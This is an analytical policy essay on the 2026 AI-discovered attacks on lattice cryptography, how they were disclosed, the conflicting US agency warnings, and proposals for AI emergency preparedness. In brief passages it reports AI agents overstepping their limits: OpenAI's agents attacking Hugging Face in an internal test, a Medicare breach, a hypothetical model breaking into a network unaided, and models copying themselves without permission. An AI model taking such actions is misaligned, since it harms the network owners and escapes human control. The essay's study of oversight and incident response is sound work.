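Four months earlier, Anthropic had handled a practical attack on a different lattice scheme, HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a NIST digital signature standard and had survived two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The model worked mostly on its own, under a researcher who wasn't an expert in lattices.

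The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. It reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, which removed much of its appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of the paper to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the paper with working code and posted the finding to NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition 17 hours later, according to a newsletter from the security vendor qtonicquantum. They had already had weeks to check the attack privately.

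HAWK was easier to deal with than ML-KEM would be. Its small group of designers could examine the attack and withdraw the scheme, and no production system depended on it. ML-KEM is already used in ordinary internet traffic, and organisations around the world would have to replace it themselves. The July finding also came with an attack that others could run, whereas the November attack can only be assessed on paper.

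### Why review in private, and why say something sooner

Private review protects the public from false alarms as well as attackers. Claude's other main result in July was an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude found the attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Some public claims of attacks on lattice cryptography have also failed. In 2024 a researcher published a quantum attack on lattice problems, and reviewers quickly found a fatal flaw. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, said peer review had worked as it should. On 31 July 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, posted a draft that seemed to threaten ML-KEM, ML-DSA and related schemes. According to the security company Keyfactor, three other researchers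 proved about two weeks later that his argument couldn't lead to an efficient attack. Open review found the problems in both cases, but users heard about the possible threat before anyone knew whether it was real. Anthropic could have published on 16 November and let other cryptographers check the papers. That would have given everyone equal access but risked two weeks of alarm over a result that might be wrong.

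According to The Tech Portal, some experts complained to CNN that the secrecy had left internet users and company boards knowing so little that they panicked needlessly. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had received a draft, publicly assured people on 30 November that the finding didn't affect major cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. The next day he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left this reassurance to "random folks like me".

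His complaint is about what Anthropic should have said during the private review, and it doesn't show that the company should have skipped the review. Anthropic could have issued a holding statement of two or three sentences, saying that it had a theoretical result, that it knew of no effect on systems in use, and that outside cryptographers were checking the result before publication on 30 November. This information would not have helped an attacker.

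One reasonable objection is that a reviewer might have found a way to extend the attack, and Anthropic would have had to withdraw its reassurance. Anthropic could have reduced this risk by saying what it had tested and that the review wasn't finished. Another is that reassurance may not work, since Aaronson had already said that deployed systems were safe and the rumours continued anyway. But he didn't speak for Anthropic, and he couldn't tell people when they would be able to check for themselves.

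A statement on 16 November might have started the rumours. By 29 November they had already started, so Anthropic had little left to protect by not saying that a finding existed. The evidence of harm is thin and comes mostly from posts and comments by people in the industry, but a short statement that weekend would have had almost no downside. Companies that use private review could write a statement at the start and publish it if the news leaks.

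### The American statements of 2 December

The NSA issued its warning and a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director two days after Anthropic published its papers. The two documents both mention recent discoveries by AI companies, but in quite different tones.

| | NSA alone | NSA, CISA and National Cyber Director |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | Industry and the public |
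| What the companies found | Discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" | Discoveries that affect "some cryptography currently in use" |
| Level of danger | With quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information | No "immediate and widespread threat" from recent AI advances |
| Advice | Immediately speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography | Government and industry should upgrade quickly, together |

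The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The NSA was describing the combined danger from the discoveries and quantum computers, while the joint statement assessed only the recent AI advances. A threat can also be significant without being both immediate and widespread, since it might affect a few systems now or many later. The joint wording allows for either, so it gives a hospital or bank little help in deciding which systems to replace first.

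The agencies made the joint assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". They needed the companies' technical knowledge, but outsiders can't tell how much of the assessment the government checked for itself. By contrast, anyone with the necessary mathematics could read the papers on Anthropic's lattice attack and disagree with them.

At first, reporters couldn't tell whether the NSA was referring to Anthropic's papers. Matishak and Martin noted that the agency had mentioned several companies and left its advice on the lattice standards unchanged. A US official then told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official wouldn't say which companies had reported it, and it remained unclear what the discovery was, which systems it affected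 or how serious it was.

Others guessed at an explanation. The investor Nic Carter suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way to attack older cryptography with ordinary computers, or that the NSA might be worried about lattices after all, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, argued that the weakness was in elliptic curves, citing the NSA's past advice and a change in Google's Chrome browser. The NSA did tell operators to remove several widely used methods, but those methods already lacked its approval for national security systems, and the NSA didn't say in the guidance that anyone had broken them.

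Some headlines went further than the evidence. The NSA had said that security was affected, but the title of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, presented this as broken encryption. On the same day, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

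Officials had a stronger reason for secrecy than Anthropic had in November. If a discovery affects cryptography in use, naming the algorithm tells other researchers and foreign intelligence agencies where to look. The repair also takes much longer than a software patch. Federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange, and until the end of 2031 for signatures. The NSA warned that adversaries are also collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. New encryption can't protect the copies they already have. A 90-day timetable like Project Glasswing's for software flaws would therefore leave most users exposed.

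The government could still tell people what to do without naming the discovery. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA's guidance allows larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap, and recommends isolating and monitoring systems that can't be repaired immediately. But the agencies didn't clearly explain how the two statements fitted together. They could have said whether their warning concerned the lattice papers, since an official soon confirmed that it didn't, without naming anything sensitive.

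Late on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly supported the government's advice. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said "new information" had led the company to bring its deadline for the move forward from 2029 to 2027, with most critical systems due by the end of March, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. He may have meant only the public warning, but if Cloudflare knew more, its customers could see that it was hurrying and could not tell why.

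## Proposals for standing emergency arrangements

On 2 December the American agencies issued two warnings that gave a hospital little idea how worried to be. The agencies could have agreed on the wording, and on who calls whom, before any discovery. Several researchers have proposed permanent arrangements of this kind, and governments have begun to build a few. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the researchers' designs in a real capability jump.

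### A registry of if-then plans

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, a collection of plans for emergencies that haven't happened yet. An independent technical panel with rotating membership would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans that state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. A public authority would run the registry and require a standard format so that it could compare the plans.

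The scenarios could be shared widely, but only the authority and the organisations concerned would see the plans. The authority would look for steps that nobody has taken on and steps that two organisations both intend to take, then suggest changes. Drills and real incidents would supply new scenarios.

Organisations with good plans would earn rewards such as lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power or eligibility for government contracts. An organisation might also put up a bond, which it would lose if its own trigger was met and it failed to act. Its score would affect how closely auditors examined it.

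The case for these arrangements depends on what organisations expect of one another. Suppose a response works only if five organisations all do their part. If each organisation thinks every other has an independent 80% chance of acting, it puts the chance that all four others will act at $0.8^4$, or about 41%. Suppose also that a successful response is worth twice what an organisation gives up by acting. Each then needs that chance to be above 50%, so it holds back. If reading the others' plans raises its confidence in each of them to 95%, the chance rises to about 81% and it acts.

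Mengesha cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay. The registry would help with only part of that problem, because organisations would learn from it what the others will do but not how dangerous a model is.

### A sample entry

In a hypothetical scenario, an unreleased model in a sealed test breaks into a well-defended company network without human help. It exploits an unknown flaw in server software that hospitals and utilities also use. A developer and a cyber defence agency have each written a plan without seeing the other's.

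| | Developer's plan | Agency's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts | Government testers confirm a developer's report |
| First step | On day 1, report to the agency and the software's maintainers, and cut off access for everyone outside a small internal team | Ask the testers to repeat the experiment, which takes 5 days |
| Next step | Restore outside access when the maintainers release a patch, expected on day 14 | Warn hospitals and utilities within 2 days of confirmation |
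| Resources | 20 engineers to help the maintainers | 10 staff to answer operators' questions |

Together, the plans keep the testers out until day 14, although each is sensible by itself. The tests therefore end on day 19, and the warning may not go out until day 21. By then, attackers with a model like Mythos Preview could have spent a week turning the patch into an exploit.

If both plans were in the registry, the authority could see that the agency was waiting for a test that the developer's plan prevents. The developer could then exempt two named testers from the lockdown. They would finish by day 6, and by day 8 the agency could tell operators to have staff ready for an urgent patch the following week, without naming the software. The authority would also see that neither plan mentions rival developers, whose models may soon find the same flaw.

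This conflict is easy to resolve because both sides want the software patched. If the agency instead wanted to delay the model's release by six months, the registry would reveal the disagreement early but wouldn't resolve it.

### What health, nuclear and infrastructure rules offer

Mengesha borrows from older systems in which organisations agree on procedures before an emergency.

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak, and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if it may be an international emergency. An outbreak qualifies if it meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade.

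A reporting deadline that applies before the facts are certain would suit AI well. On this timetable, OpenAI would have reported the Medicare breach by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. But the health regulations require governments to report, and in AI a company usually learns of an incident first. Foreign laboratories can also test for a virus once they have a sample, whereas nobody can examine an unreleased model without the developer's help. Mengesha notes that countries still can't carry out the regulations as fully as they have promised, and sees this as a reason to start early.

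The International Atomic Energy Agency rates nuclear events on a scale from 0 to 7, where each level is roughly ten times as serious as the one below and Chernobyl was a 7. The scale also covers events in which safety systems failed but nobody was hurt. AI policy has no equivalent, and the severity scale that developers are drafting covers only safeguard bypasses. A scale like the nuclear one could have given the Hugging Face attack a fairly high rating even though it injured nobody.

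AI incidents are harder to classify than reactor faults. In one of Mengesha's examples, a cyberattack spreads into a laboratory's biosafety controls. A scale that rates events also has no obvious place for a model that could do great harm but hasn't yet done any. And early ratings can still be uncertain. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident a 4 and raised it to 7 a month later.

In the United States, each sector of critical infrastructure has a lead agency, such as the Treasury for banks and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. These agencies have standing contacts with owners and operators, so they could send out a warning about a dangerous model without building a new network. But a model that is good at hacking threatens many sectors at once, so the lead agencies would all need the same information at about the same time. None of them is responsible for the model itself,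 so another body would still have to question the developer.

### Designs for the response itself

The registry would coordinate plans but leave their content to the organisations that file them. Other proposals give more detail about what the plans should contain.

China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the country's emergency law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery phases. Official guidelines from September 2025 apply the same phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

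Chinese companies must already register public-facing models and pass a security assessment, but the 31 risks in the national standard mostly concern issues such as content and discrimination. Zhang and colleagues would add tests for catastrophic risks and require each developer to have a policy that names dangerous capabilities in advance and sets out safeguards for each. For the later phases, they suggest suspending a dangerous model even for the company's own staff, investigating failures without blaming individuals, and holding regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses. They would also have computing providers watch for models that copy themselves without permission.

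China has a compulsory checkpoint that the United States lacks. But it applies only when a developer wants to offer a model to the public, so a similar checkpoint would not have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies mainly serve the first two phases and may work less well against unforeseen dangers.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, is more about what governments could agree on after a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues think global rules may be politically possible only then, so governments should have draft agreements ready. For example, an American-led draft on refrigerant gases existed for years before countries adopted it at Kigali in 2016.

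Their plan also includes private lines between decision-makers, modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. National institutes such as AISI would get formal roles in a crisis as well as in research. Governments would define in advance what activates their emergency powers, and courts could limit those powers. Industry associations would carry emergency messages along the supply chain, including to energy and telecommunications companies, and companies would agree on their roles beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that competition currently makes such agreements unlikely.

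A formal crisis role wouldn't guarantee that an institute could see the model, though, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

A plan can also go by the clock. The first 72 hours might look like this:

| Hours | Main task | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Save the logs, record which version of the model was running and restrict access | Developer |
| 6–24 | Write a preliminary report that separates what staff saw from what they think it means | Developer, with an outside evaluator checking the evidence |
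| 24–48 | Decide whether to stop access, warn other developers or contact foreign governments | Officials, on experts' advice |
| 48–72 | Tell the public whether access has stopped, who is investigating and when to expect news | Officials and developer |

This schedule is useful because it has experts assess how likely a model is to cause harm but leaves the decision to shut it down to officials, who answer to the public for the consequences. Sharing information according to who needs it also allows an early public statement that leaves out details that would help attackers.

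The timetable is probably too tight for real verification. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and still couldn't check everything. An evaluator with 18 hours could check that the logs existed and that the developer's account was plausible. The timetable also starts only when somebody recognises an incident, and OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach.

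### What governments had built by December

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold regular talks on AI, with a meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before that meeting that the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports.

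The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). By early December, there was no public sign that the channel was working. Another meeting was expected that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

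Basic questions about the channel were still open. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked how the text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not explain what would happen after an alert.

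The Straits Times also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who gives a good reason to want the channel. If American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. But the channel's usefulness depends on how quickly developers report breaches to their own governments. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Washington could have used the channel only after OpenAI had found the breach and told American officials.

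In the United States, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The Force will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

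*The Task Force Is Real*, in the newsletter The White Rabbit Report (2026), relays Politico's account of the Force's charter. The charter gives the Force 120 days, with a possible extension, to report on subjects that include risks, cybersecurity, standards for models and overregulation. If the 120 days began when Trump named Clayton, the report is due around 1 February 2027. On this account, the Force advises on policy and has no stated role in an emergency. Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*, from late November, mentions the Force but no results from it.

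The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November to organise its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force is also the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Coordination between the two makes sense, but a developer whose agents have broken into somebody's network may hesitate to tell Clayton's group if it expects the group to inform prosecutors.

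Joint exercises would be a cheaper way to prepare. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend them, and Chatham House has run its own. Public accounts of the main episodes of 2026 don't mention officials and developers rehearsing together, though they may have done so privately. Responders to the Fort McMurray fire thought their exercises had helped.

### Would organisations file honest plans?

If a developer files a plan to hold back a dangerous model for 30 days, officials learn that they needn't offer anything in return for the delay. Mengesha accepts that companies like to stay vague because it preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and proposes restricting who can read sensitive material or delaying its disclosure. That helps against competitors, but the regulator, which is often the other party to the bargain, would still read the plan. Restricting access also matters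 for antitrust reasons, since rivals that read one another's release plans could appear to be coordinating them.

Mengesha admits that organisations may also file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out. The bond is his strongest remedy. Like the penalty for racing in the earlier game, it works only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what a company would gain by breaking its promise. If the chance of detection is 50%, a company that would lose $100 million by delaying would need to post a bond of more than $200 million. A bond that large gives the company good reason to set its trigger too high for any model to reach, so the authority would have to judge the triggers as well as the promised actions. Companies can also withdraw promises that carry no penalty. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development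 if its safety measures were inadequate.

Mengesha's broader reply is that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, and that even a few willing participants reduce one another's uncertainty. He thinks a country, a pair of allies or a group of companies could start without a global agreement. The argument is persuasive for the simplest version, which needs only some scenarios, participants willing to file plans, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. It is weaker if regulators reward good plans with lighter regulation, because an empty plan could then leave the public less safe than no plan.

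False alarms are a problem for any design with triggers. Suppose 1 new model in 20 is dangerous, and tests catch 90% of those but wrongly flag 10% of the rest. Out of 100 models, the tests would on average raise 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones. About two alarms in three would be false, and officials might soon ignore them. Mengesha treats this as a real drawback and wants regular reviews of the whole system. Matching the response to the evidence would also help, so that a first alarm leads only to a phone call and a second test.

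### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best and stress that they don't want a crisis. They argue that the 2008 financial crisis led to lasting reforms because it hurt all the major powers, its causes were fairly clear, and capable institutions with enough authority already existed. COVID-19 was just as urgent, but governments disputed its origin, experts became politically divisive, and the WHO was too weak to coordinate a response.

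In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that anyone should count on a crisis to produce good policy. Near misses rarely make national headlines. Investigators may not discover AI's part in a cyberattack until public attention has moved on. The first shock might also involve something fairly minor, such as a faked video, and leave legislators with laws and fixed positions that don't suit the larger danger. He compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against the kind of attack it had faced in the previous war.

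The events of 2026 support part of this argument. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody but got political attention, and OpenAI identified its own part within days. Even so, Congress had passed no new law by the end of November. Leicht's fear of a badly chosen response fits the Fable 5 order better, since officials had to use a law designed for something else. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that officials resorted to that law because nobody had prepared a better option.

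Both sides want to prepare before the next shock. Leicht would put more effort into tracing AI's role in harmful events and into building alliances with groups, such as unions, that a crisis might suddenly make influential. The proposals differ in how much they depend on the right crisis. An agreed list of contacts could help with a minor incident next week, while a draft treaty is of little use until governments are ready to sign it.
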